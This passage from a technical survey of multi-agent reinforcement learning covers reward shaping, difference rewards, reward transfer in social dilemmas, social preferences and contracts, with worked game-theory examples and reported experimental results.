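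If agent 1 matches agent 2's choice with probability q, the risky branch is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which is more than the safe branch's 9 only if q is above 0.95. Always matching is an equilibrium, but so is taking the safe branch, as long as agent 2 would choose each action at least 5% of the time. Untrained agents match about half the time, so their expected reward from the risky branch is about 0.

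Devlin and Kudenko tried two sets of potentials, with γ = 1. Both gave 5 to the start and 10 to the risky branch. The helpful set also gave 15 to the state where the choices match, and the misleading set gave 15 to the state where they don't. All other states got 0. If the potential drops to zero at the end, the three bonuses in each episode are:

| Outcome | Original return | Helpful potentials | Misleading potentials | Return with either |
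|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky branch, choices match | 10 | +5, +5, −15 | +5, −10, 0 | 5 |
| Risky branch, no match | −10 | +5, −10, 0 | +5, +5, −15 | −15 |
| Safe branch | 9 | −5, 0, 0 | −5, 0, 0 | 4 |

The bonuses always total −5, so q still has to be above 0.95 for the risky branch to be the better choice. But the potentials strongly affected what the agents learned in 100 training runs. Without shaping, the agents learned to match 72% of the time. They learned to match every time with the helpful potentials. With the misleading ones, they never did and took the safe branch. The misled agents settled after 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 without shaping.

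The agents in this experiment kept a table of estimated returns. Devlin and Kudenko prove that, for such agents, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates for each state. A bad initial estimate only delays a single agent that would learn the best policy anyway. But when two agents learn together, their early choices determine what each comes to expect from the other, and those expectations can become permanent.

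No potential-based reward made the agents settle on mismatched choices, but plain bonuses did. In another test, the agents received 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for reaching the state without a match. The total reward was then 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 for failing to match, 20 for matching and 9 for taking the safe branch, and the agents learned to mismatch.

The potential must drop to zero at the end. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) considers the same game when the state without a match keeps a potential of M at the end and all other potentials are 0. Failing to match then gives a reward of M − 10, while matching gives 10. If M is above 20, failing to match gives the higher reward, so the game gains a new equilibrium.

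### Letting a model write the bonuses

Devlin and Kudenko later showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that potentials can also change during training. Several recent methods therefore let a language model or another learned system supply them. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses changing potentials because it computes them from estimates of each agent's contribution, which shift during training. In *LLM-ALSO* (2026), a language model adjusts the weights of a fixed list of components, such as approaching food or spreading out over the map, and the program tests later changes against keeping the potentials unchanged.

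*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) builds potentials from GPT-4o's rankings. In one rescue task, an agent lost reward when its teammate made progress while it did nothing useful. For the bonuses to cancel, the agent must get this penalty back elsewhere in the episode, so idling lowers its total reward no more than before. The penalty may help a lazy agent discover useful actions sooner, but it can't give the agent a new incentive to work.

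*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the original reward completely with the output of a network, which is trained to give higher rewards to stretches of play that earned more of the original reward. Abboud and Gal prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same if the new reward keeps every agent's ordering of outcomes, but the proof assumes that nothing happens by chance. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, and the new reward makes them worth 0, 9 and 10. The order is the same, but a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes, worth 5 on average, was better than the middle outcome under the original reward and is worse under the new one. The agents in their experiments choose actions at random with learned probabilities, so the proof doesn't cover them.

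Those experiments used a grid where each agent had to reach a series of destinations. An agent earned 0.01 for every waypoint it entered along its route, delivered every 20 steps. With 16 agents and one of the two training algorithms, the total original reward was 2,156 for *ARMS*, 1,307 for a hand-written potential and 1,213 without shaping. But the 16 *ARMS* agents together reached only about one destination every two episodes, because they had learned to step back and forth over a waypoint. The original reward gave a bonus for entering a waypoint without subtracting it when the agent left, and the learned reward had the same flaw.

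More exploration raised this to about eight arrivals per episode. On new maps, the 16 agents collided about a third less often than agents trained with the other two rewards. Abboud and Gal report arrivals only for their own method, so it isn't clear how much better that method is at the actual task.

### Paying each agent for its own effect

Under a team reward, an agent also has to work out whether a good result was its own doing. A difference reward compares the result with what would have happened without the agent's action:

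Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by a default).

Here z is the joint action, G is the team's objective, and the default is usually to do nothing. The idea goes back to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), which called it the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film, because it treats the agent as if it had never existed.

The part subtracted from G(z) depends on the other agents' actions and the default, but not on agent i's action. So if agent i changes its action while the others keep theirs, its difference reward Dᵢ and G change by the same amount, and any change that increases Dᵢ also helps the team.

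Suppose three robots can fetch two parcels. Each parcel adds 2 to the team's reward and each trip subtracts 1, so the team does best when two robots go, for a total of 2. The table shows what one robot receives under three reward schemes. In the last column, the robots that go split the value of the fetched parcels equally, and each loses 1 for its own trip.

| Other robots that go | Team reward: go / stay | Difference reward: go / stay | Equal shares: go / stay |
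|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 / 2 | −1 / 0 | ⅓ / 0 |

With equal shares, the third robot gains ⅓ by going but lowers the team reward by 1. The team reward and the difference reward are both higher if it stays. In every row, going instead of staying changes these two rewards by the same amount.

The difference reward has a clearer advantage in a larger warehouse. Suppose there are 100 such groups, G is their combined total, and every robot goes half the time. Going then increases G by ½ on average, but the other 99 groups make G vary with a standard deviation of about 6.6. A robot would need about 2,800 episodes before that gain was twice its standard error. With the difference reward, the other groups' contributions cancel exactly, so the robot needs only 24 episodes.

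A baseline in a policy gradient also subtracts a quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. COMA, a method from 2018, uses such a baseline by comparing the value of the agent's action with the average value of the actions it might have taken, holding the other agents' actions fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes COMA as separate from reward shaping because it changes the training update rather than the reward.

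Difference rewards are harder to calculate when agents act in turn. Suppose one language model writes a plan and another uses it to solve a problem. If we delete the plan but keep the finished solution, the result is still correct and the planner gets no credit. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the earlier agents' actions fixed and estimates how the later agents would have responded if one agent had acted differently. Running the whole team again for every alternative would take a lot of computation, so the method samples the later agents' responses and scores them with a simple model of the team reward that has a separate term for each agent's action.

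In a test with sixteen agents, the squared error of these credit estimates was 30 times smaller than when every agent got the same credit. Tests with language models measured training regret, the reward lost during training compared with the best possible. Regret was 61% lower than with shared credit on programming problems, and 17% lower than with the best similar method on science questions. A model with a separate term for each agent can't represent a reward that depends on a combination of actions, such as two agents choosing differently, so Deshmukh and colleagues add terms for pairs of agents for such rewards.

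*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) rewards each language model according to how much the team's result changes when that model is removed. *s³* (2026), which trains swarms of language models, deliberately gives every message and action the team's advantage instead of estimating each model's contribution. It calculates that advantage using other teams working on the same problem as the baseline.

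All these methods need an agreed G. A difference reward preserves the team's goal, which may not be the agent's own. In the charging bay, let G be the number of robots that charge. A robot that enters while the other waits gets 1, but if both enter, each gets 0 − 1 = −1. The robot's own reward never penalized entering. The difference reward discourages blocking because it also counts the other robot's charging. When agents have different rewards, someone must first combine them into a G, which means choosing units and weights, just as averaging the rewards does.

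### Individual rewards as temporary help

Designers often find it easier to reward events, such as a good pass in football, than to give every state a potential. *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes a similar approach for language-model teams, in which each agent receives the team reward plus a score for its own role, weighted equally. Such bonuses don't generally cancel out, so they can pull an agent away from the team's goal.

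A bonus can also be right in one situation and wrong in another. Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues, in *Learning in Complex Domains*, describe a team of rovers that earns reward only when two of them observe the same site. Rewarding a rover for approaching a site helps if another rover is already there and is useless otherwise.

A simple precaution is to phase out the bonuses during training. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) reduces their weight from 1 to 0 over the first 15 million steps, so that its agents finish training on the true reward. But agents can forget the skills they learned from the bonuses if the team reward is too rare to reinforce them.

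*Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces IRAT, a method meant to help agents learn from individual rewards without changing the team's goal. It trains two policies for each agent. The individual policy learns from the agent's own frequent rewards and chooses the actions during training. The team policy learns only from the team reward, using the same episodes with a correction because the individual policy chose the actions. Early in training, a penalty keeps the team policy close to the individual one, so the team policy picks up basic skills. That penalty fades while another grows, drawing the individual policy towards the team policy. After training, the agents use only the team policy.

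They tested IRAT on small tasks where the individual rewards were flawed in different ways:

| Task | Individual reward | Team reward | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey | Approach and touch the prey | 20 if at least two predators touch the same prey | It doesn't mention cooperation |
| Spread | Be near an undiscovered landmark | 10 for each landmark that at least two agents reach together | Discovering a landmark makes the reward drop, because the next one is further away |
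| Attack | Approach the target without colliding | 20 if all three agents reach it together | The target is so small that the agents must collide |

IRAT earned the highest team reward in all three. In Spread, the other methods found at most one of the two landmarks.

A harder test used a football simulator with five players a side. The team reward was 1 for a goal, and individual rewards covered positioning, shooting, passing and possession. IRAT averaged six goals per game within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Players trained only on individual rewards improved at first but scored fewer goals after about 15 million steps, as they found better ways to collect those rewards. Training on goals alone matched IRAT near the end of the 50 million steps, so the individual rewards sped up learning but didn't lead to a better team. The individual rewards didn't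 produce much passing either, since every method learned to dribble into the box and shoot, which was enough to beat the scripted opponents.

In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025) separate the rewards more strictly. Their method, MATE, gives each agent a policy for each extra reward, another for the true reward, and a controller that chooses which policy acts at each step. The controller learns only from the true reward, so it can stop using a policy that doesn't help. All the policies learn from the same experience. They show that the method converges to the best policy for simple table-based learning, but they don't show this for the neural networks in their experiments.

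One test of MATE used a StarCraft battle with three marines, where the true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The extra reward was for damage dealt, which gives a marine no reason to protect itself. Agents that learned directly from this extra reward, alone or mixed with the true one, won about half their battles. The true reward on its own was too rare to learn from. Only MATE and IRAT won close to 100% of their battles. The result is clear, but it comes from one small map, and MATE has to train several policies for every agent.

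More recent work tries to learn the individual rewards instead of writing them by hand. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) compares finished episodes by their final result and uses the comparisons to infer a reward for each agent's earlier steps. The method had the highest average score on all nine scenarios of a newer StarCraft benchmark and on four robot-control tasks. The paper also analyzes when an agent's updates serve the team, but only under the learned team reward, which may differ from the real one.

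### Why a conflict between goals remains

In IRAT and MATE, the designer can settle any conflict between rewards in advance, because the team reward always takes priority. Agents with different rewards of their own have no such rule, and potential-based shaping can't supply one. Write J̃ᵢ for agent i's return with shaping. Then J̃ᵢ(π) = Jᵢ(π) − Φᵢ(s₀) for every joint policy π, so

max J̃ᵢ(π′) − J̃ᵢ(π) = max Jᵢ(π′) − Jᵢ(π).

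For any joint policy, each agent's gap therefore stays the same, whether measured against its best response or its ideal. The same outcomes remain Pareto-optimal. If two robots need the only charging bay, the one that waits is still 1 short of its ideal, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

When the episode ends after each agent makes a single choice, shaping has no effect on that choice, because the bonus is −Φᵢ(s₀) whatever the agent does. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, each player's payoff changes by the same amount in every outcome, so defecting is still better for both players.

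The constant affects max-min and the Nash product, because both depend on the zero point of each agent's returns. If the fragile-goods robot starts in a state with a potential of 1 and the ordinary robots' potentials are 0, max-min on the shaped returns chooses p = ⅓ instead of ⅔. A program that trains for either objective should therefore use the original returns.

Shaping can still help agents with different rewards if a better equilibrium already exists. Devlin and Kudenko cite work by Babes and colleagues on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent with shaping led one without it to a joint policy with a higher average reward. If the game repeats, cooperation can be an equilibrium because a player can punish defection in later rounds. Shaping can then steer the players towards it. In a single round, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, and no choice of potentials can make it one.

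## Can changing what agents are rewarded for make them cooperate?

Changing the payoffs can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, even in a single round. One way to change them is reward transfer, in which an agent gives part of its reward to another agent.

### Sharing rewards in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one agent defects, it earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Each agent now passes a share t of its reward to the other. With original rewards r₁ and r₂, agent 1 ends up with

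(1 − t) r₁ + t r₂.

| Agent 1's reward after the transfers | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3 | 5t |
| Agent 1 defects | 5(1 − t) | 1 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 earns more by cooperating when 3 > 5(1 − t), that is, when t > 0.4. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 earns more by cooperating when 5t > 1, that is, when t > 0.2. From t = 0.4 upwards, defecting never earns more than cooperating, so cooperation dominates.

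A smaller transfer can still help. When t is between 0.2 and 0.4, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, as in Chicken. At t = 0.3, a lone defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator gets 1.5, so both do better than if both defected.

Now halve all of agent 2's payoffs. Without transfers, both agents would still defect. With transfers, the hardest case for each agent is again a partner that cooperates:

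- Agent 1 cooperates if 3(1 − t) + 1.5t > 5(1 − t), which requires t above 4/7, or about 0.57.
- Agent 2 cooperates if 1.5(1 − t) + 3t > 2.5(1 − t), which requires t above 0.25.

The thresholds differ because agent 1 gives up 2 to bring agent 2 a benefit of 1.5, while agent 2 gives up only 1 to bring agent 1 a benefit of 3. An engineer who only rewrites the training rewards could give each agent its own weight, 0.57 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

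This isn't possible with real payments, because agent 1 receives whatever share agent 2 passes on. If agent 1 passed on 4/7 of its reward and agent 2 only ¼, agent 1 would gain 3/7 · 2 ≈ 0.86 by defecting and lose only ¼ · 1.5 ≈ 0.38. Agent 1 would cooperate only if agent 2 also passed on 4/7, or if agent 1 passed on more than 81% of its own reward.

The threshold of 0.57 is above ½ because agent 1's cooperation now lowers the total reward. In the halved game, the total is 4.5 if both agents cooperate, but 5 if only agent 2 does. At t = ½, each agent maximises this total, so agent 1 needs a higher weight to cooperate. As with averaging, the units of reward determine which outcome counts as best for the group.

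### The smallest transfer that works

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calculates the largest share of their own rewards that agents in a game can keep while cooperation is dominant, meaning it is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. For the first game above, this share is 0.6. The paper counts a game as a social dilemma only if every act of cooperation raises the total reward, so the halved game does not qualify. In games that do qualify, splitting all rewards equally always makes cooperation dominant, because each agent then receives the average reward, which rises whenever the total does.

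Agents can often keep more of their own reward and still have reason to cooperate if each gives the rest to the agent that can help it. Suppose n agents stand in a ring. An agent that cooperates gives the next agent a reward of 3, and one that defects earns 1 for itself. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Defecting then brings an agent s, while cooperating brings it 3(1 − s)/(n − 1). Cooperating is at least as rewarding as defecting only if s is at most 3/(n + 2), which is 0.6 for three agents and 0.25 for ten. If each agent instead gives the rest only to the neighbour that can help it, cooperating brings 3(1 − s), so every agent can keep up to ¾ of its reward, whatever the size of the ring.

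For less regular games, Willis and colleagues use a linear program to choose how much of its reward each agent passes to each of the others. The program maximises the share kept by the agent that keeps least. It has one condition for every agent and every combination of the others' actions, so three agents require 12 conditions and twenty require more than ten million.

Sharing rewards equally cannot assign different roles to identical agents. In one three-player game, the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If each player keeps 0.6 of its reward and shares the rest equally, all three outcomes with a single defector are equilibria, but the players have no way to tell who should defect. They can choose the defector in advance and use unequal transfers to make each player's assigned role its dominant strategy, but then each player can keep at most 3/11 of its own reward.

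Similarly, in the charging bay, any t strictly between 0 and 1 gives a robot a reason to wait when the other enters, but two unlabelled robots still can't tell which of them should enter.

In larger games, researchers have to find the threshold by training agents. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) first trained agents with separate networks on their own rewards. They then gradually reduced the share of its own reward that each agent kept, divided the rest equally among the others, and looked for the point where the total original reward recovered.

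In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples in patches that never regrow after someone takes the last apple. When the agents kept 33% of their rewards, the total reward was 295. When they kept 29%, it was 540, and keeping less did not raise it further. In CleanUp, the game with the polluted river, the total reward was highest when agents kept 25%. A team reward would leave each of the seven agents with only 14%, so they could keep about twice as much and still cooperate.

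Keeping more of their own reward also helped the agents learn. In a separate test without the gradual reduction, agents did best at these thresholds, ahead of agents with a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger individual reward makes it easier to credit an agent for its own actions. The estimates come from five runs per setting. Agents that had not first learned to be selfish could cooperate while keeping slightly more of their reward.

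Sharing rewards didn't help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, but adding players one at a time during training did. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, and green ones reward everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent would do better in the long run by eating green ones. Agents trained from scratch failed to learn this because the benefit came so much later, and they ate almost nothing but red ones.

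### Mixing individual and shared rewards

Instead of passing rewards between agents, a designer can add a shared reward to each agent's own. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, train each agent on

(1 − α) · individual reward + α · shared reward,

where α can differ between agents. Suppose the other agents are doing their part in the outcome with the highest shared reward. One agent could gain G in individual reward by deviating, at a cost of L in shared reward. It has no reason to deviate if αL > (1 − α)G, or

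α > G / (G + L).

If this holds for every agent, the outcome is an equilibrium. In the original prisoner's dilemma, suppose the shared reward is the average of the two payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator gains the defector 2 and lowers the average by 0.5, from 3 to 2.5, so α has to be above 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The other agent's payoff counts for half of the average, so its weight at this threshold is 0.4, the same as before.

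However, the result guarantees only that the best shared outcome is one of the equilibria, and the agents may settle on a different one.

Their experiments test how the mixture affects performance on the shared task. In one, four predators have to surround a prey on a 10 × 10 grid. In the other, four agents each play a note, and only 48 of the 20,736 combinations form a valid chord. Each agent's individual reward encourages its preferred way of doing the task. The team tried 23 combinations of preferences with different values of α and found that some mixtures did better than the shared reward alone.

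They then searched for the best values of α. After 34 training runs, the predators caught the prey in 17.7 steps on average, less than half as many as with the strongest alternative. The four α values were between 0.09 and 0.35, so the individual rewards had most of the weight. For the chords, the best values were between 0.49 and 0.98, and the score was more than three times the score with the shared reward alone.

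This seems to conflict with the theory, in which individual preferences can at best do no harm, but the theory compares equilibria, and the agents first have to find one. Three of the four predator preferences came from policies that could already catch the prey, so these preferences probably guided the agents towards a reward they would otherwise rarely have found. This explanation doesn't cover the small benefit from mixing when the predators' preference was to move at random.

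The scores also don't measure whether the agents got to act on their preferences. That is reasonable when a preference is just a habit, but the same search would also fail to account for the interests of an agent that had them.

### Preferences about who gets what

Other methods give agents a preference about how rewards are divided. In McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, the preference is an angle called social value orientation. The program computes the angle

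θ = arctan(average reward of the others / agent i's own reward)

and trains agent i on

rᵢ − w · |θᵢ* − θ|,

where θᵢ* is the agent's preferred angle and w sets how much it matters. An agent with a preferred angle of 0° wants all the reward for itself. At 45° it wants as much as the others get on average, and at 90° it wants the others to have everything. The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so the penalty is zero at 45° whether everybody earns 10 or everybody earns 1.

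McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents. In each episode, five agents drawn at random played CleanUp or HarvestPatch, a game in which agents can use up patches of apples. In some populations all agents had the same preferred angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. The equality score is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Preferred angles | HarvestPatch: total | Equality | CleanUp: total | Equality |
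|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists had the highest total reward, but a few of them earned most of it. Some agents had to eat the apples even though they all wanted the others to have them. Most learned to work for the others, and a few specialised in collecting, whichever partners they had. McKee and colleagues regard these as narrow policies. In a mixed population, the agents' different preferences help to divide the roles, and each agent's policy has to work in groups with different combinations of helpers and harvesters.

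The median agent's return served as the measure of how general the policies were, because a few very successful specialists can't raise it. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In CleanUp, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2, respectively.

These averages make diversity look more effective than it was. The uniform populations had angles of 0°, 45° or 90°, while the mixed populations had averages from 15° to 75°. The best mixed populations averaged 75°, which no uniform population matched, so some of their advantage may come from being mostly but not entirely altruistic rather than from diversity. At 45°, where the two kinds can be compared fairly, the totals differ by less than the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider range of angles raised the median in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but had no clear effect in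 CleanUp.

Inequity aversion, a model from behavioural economics, penalises differences in reward directly. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, train agent i on

rᵢ − v/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − g/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The weight v stands for envy of agents that earn more, and g for guilt towards agents that earn less. Agents collect rewards at different times, so the program compares running totals in which recent rewards count most.

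In the original prisoner's dilemma, a guilty agent gets 5 − 5g for defecting against a cooperator, so it prefers to cooperate when g is above 0.4. Against a defector, it gets −5v for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it still defects. Guilt therefore makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one. A large enough reward transfer would remove the mutual-defection equilibrium.

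Guilt and envy helped agents cooperate in different games. In CleanUp, some agents have to clean the river without being rewarded for it, and in groups of five guilty agents, two came to do this regularly. Envy worked better in Harvest, where agents have to hold back from picking too many apples. One envious agent out of five was enough, because it fined the agents that took too much. Each fine took 50 reward from the target and 1 from the sender, so the group lost a great deal of reward to fines even as it picked more apples.

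Both kinds of penalty help because they come soon after the harmful behaviour. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

### Paying others to help

An agent can also learn which rewards are worth giving to others. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent has a second network that observes what the others do and sends each of them a reward, up to a fixed limit. The recipients learn from their original rewards plus the ones they are given. After they update their policies, the giver plays again. It then adjusts the rewards it gives according to how they changed the recipients' learning and how this affected its own original reward, minus a penalty for the amount it gave.

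Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble learning how to reward other agents because such a reward usually changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes. Yang and colleagues compare approaches in Escape Room, where one agent has to pull a lever and lose 1 so that another can leave through a door and gain 10. Two agents with learned incentives came close to the best total of 9. Agents without incentives ended with a negative total, and agents that treated giving a reward as just another action succeeded only in some runs.

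A contract sets the rule for payments before anyone acts. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract whose payments depend on states and actions. If everyone accepts, the contract is binding. The agents can still act as they like, but the payments follow automatically. If anyone refuses, the agents play the original game without it.

In the halved prisoner's dilemma, a contract could require a defector to pay the other agent slightly more than 2. Neither agent pays when both cooperate, so agent 1 still gets 3 and agent 2 still gets 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator would give agent 1 less than 3 and agent 2 less than 0.5, so both do better by cooperating. They also do better by cooperating if the other defects, because a lone cooperator receives the payment, while the payments cancel if both defect.

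Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can propose any contract and, at every point, do what is best for themselves from then on, the result maximises the total reward. But the proposer receives the entire gain, because it only has to offer the other agents as much as they would get without a contract.

| Arrangement in the halved game | What happens | Agent 1 ends up with | Agent 2 ends up with |
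|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both defect | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each passes on 4/7 of its reward | Both cooperate | 2.14 | 2.36 |
| A defector pays slightly over 2 | Both cooperate | 3 | 1.5 |
| Agent 1 proposes its best contract | Only agent 2 cooperates | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 proposes its best contract | Only agent 2 cooperates | 1 | 4 |

The theorem assumes that everyone can see the full state and that only one agent makes proposals. With several proposers, the result may no longer maximise the total.

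In one of their experiments, an ambulance loses 100 in reward for every step before it gets past a merge, while each car in front of it loses 1 per step. Letting the ambulance through leaves the cars worse off, so they can all gain only if the ambulance compensates them. It could offer a contract that gave each car more reward the farther the car stayed behind it. Agents with these contracts earned a significantly higher total reward than separately trained agents.

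In HarvestPatch's predecessor Harvest and in CleanUp, contracts also did better than separate training and voluntary gifts, except in a two-agent version of Harvest where the agents barely interfered with each other. Gifts don't commit the giver to anything, and Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifts can't change the Nash equilibria. The researchers had to design the possible contracts for each game by hand, such as a payment for each piece of waste an agent cleaned up.

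### Will agents agree, and can others exploit them?

Whoever sets the transfers has a lot of power over who benefits. In the halved game, agent 2 can end up with anything from 0.5 to 4, depending on the rule and who proposed it.

Willis and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma in which one player's payoffs are about three times the other's. The smallest transfers that secure cooperation leave a surplus from the richer player's reward. If that player kept the surplus, it would want to defect again. If the surplus goes to the poorer player, both end up with 6, which the richer player may consider unfair because mutual cooperation originally gave it 9 and the poorer player 3. The surplus could instead go to a neutral party, which Willis and colleagues call the lawyer, to divide among the players that cooperated. The final rewards could then be 8 and 4, for instance.

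An agent should accept an arrangement only if it expects to do worse without it. This is easy to judge in the prisoner's dilemma, where the alternative is mutual defection, but harder in Chicken. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, a player that stays on course earns 4 if the other gives way, and each player earns 3 if both give way. A player that is confident the other will give way therefore expects to earn less by signing a contract that makes both give way.

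With more players, an agent may also be able to benefit from an agreement without joining it. *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2025) studies voluntary participation in a method that balances three aims: egoism (the agent's own return), utilitarianism (the average return) and egalitarianism (how close the agents' rewards are to the average at each step).

A federation, which combines what its members have learned, trains one policy for the average return and another for equality. Each member then trains its own weights θᵢ to maximise

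Jᵢ(θᵢ) − λᵤ/2 · ‖θᵢ − ω‖² − λₑ/2 · ‖θᵢ − ω̄‖²,

where ω and ω̄ are the weights of the two federation policies. The penalties pull the member's policy towards them, and λᵤ and λₑ control how strongly. The rewards from the environment don't change, but the agent no longer trains on them alone. In another version there is no central federation, and agents exchange weights or gradients within local groups.

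In three resource-sharing games, agents outside the federation earned less than members. However, agents trained only on their own rewards matched the federation's total in these games, and in one of them some other methods distributed rewards more equally. In CleanUp and Harvest, with three and five agents, both versions earned higher total rewards than the alternatives in the main comparison, and rewards were about as equal as under compulsory membership.

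The finding about agents outside the federation is encouraging, but the experiment assigned half the agents to be members from the start. It doesn't show whether agents would choose to join, or whether a particular member would be worse off if it left. Dong and colleagues also leave to future work the risk that others exploit the members.

In earlier experiments, changing rewards left some agents open to exploitation. Hughes and colleagues found that agents with a guilt term in their reward were easy to exploit, so nearly every agent in the group needed one for cooperation to last. Yang and colleagues paired an agent that could make payments with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The first agent learned to pay the other to cooperate while defecting itself. Their total reward was close to −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. The ordinary learner could not refuse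 the payments, which were added directly to the reward it learned from. Contracts offer some protection because any agent can reject one, but an agent with poor alternatives may still accept a contract that gives it very little.

### Serving an agent or redefining it

Suppose an engineer sets t = 1 for the two robots at the charging bay, so that each is rewarded only when the other charges. Both may then wait forever without charging. Neither can increase its new reward by entering, so each has a best-response gap of zero under the new rewards. Under its original reward, however, each could gain 1 by entering.

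To judge success, the evaluator therefore has to run the trained policies and compute every agent's return and per-agent gap using the reward functions from before the change. Otherwise, a designer could make any policy look perfect by rewriting the rewards to suit it.

Transfers only move reward between agents, so if the total of the original rewards rises, the agents must be behaving differently. But a higher total can hide a loss to one of them. In CleanUp, one of the agents trained by Willis and colleagues became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples, so its return on the original rewards was zero, while the other agents benefited from its work.

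Whether the cleaner has done badly depends on whether the transfer was real. If the others hand over some of their apples, those apples should count toward the cleaner's score under its original reward, and the payers' scores should fall by the same amount. If the transfer exists only in the training program, the cleaner receives nothing. Likewise, the agent that pulls the lever in Escape Room is 1 worse off than if it had stayed still, unless its payment is real. Relief from guilt or envy, or a closer match to a preferred angle, shouldn't count either, because none of these was part of the original reward.

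When an agent acts on behalf of a person, its original reward represents what that person wants, and changing the reward doesn't change what they want. If a delivery company's robot is given a new reward for waiting, for example, the company still needs the robot charged. Changing an agent's reward is less of a concern when nobody has a stake in the original one, as with the predators' preferred ways of hunting.

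Scoring by the original rewards is possible only if somebody still knows them, and they can be hard to recover from behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that act on

rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σₖ rₖ,

where the sum covers the other agents and λᵢ is agent i's level of altruism. It is positive for an agent that helps others, zero for a selfish one and negative for one that tries to harm them. An observer sees only what the agents do and has to work out both rᵢ and λᵢ.

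Watching a single group provably isn't enough to identify the agents' original rewards, even if the observer already knows how altruistic each agent is. Potential-based bonuses, for example, can change the rewards without changing the behaviour. The observer can identify the original rewards, up to a constant, by watching each agent in at least two groups where its partners behave differently enough. One extra agent can be enough to do this, since swapping it in for different members creates new groups.

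If an agent blocks its partners out of spite, an observer may mistake blocking for part of the agent's own goal. A helper trained to pursue that goal would then learn to block people too. In experiments, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that training for cooperation without first separating altruism from the original rewards could produce agents that worked against the others. Their method could infer the original rewards from antisocial agents in a cooking game and use those rewards to train cooperative agents.
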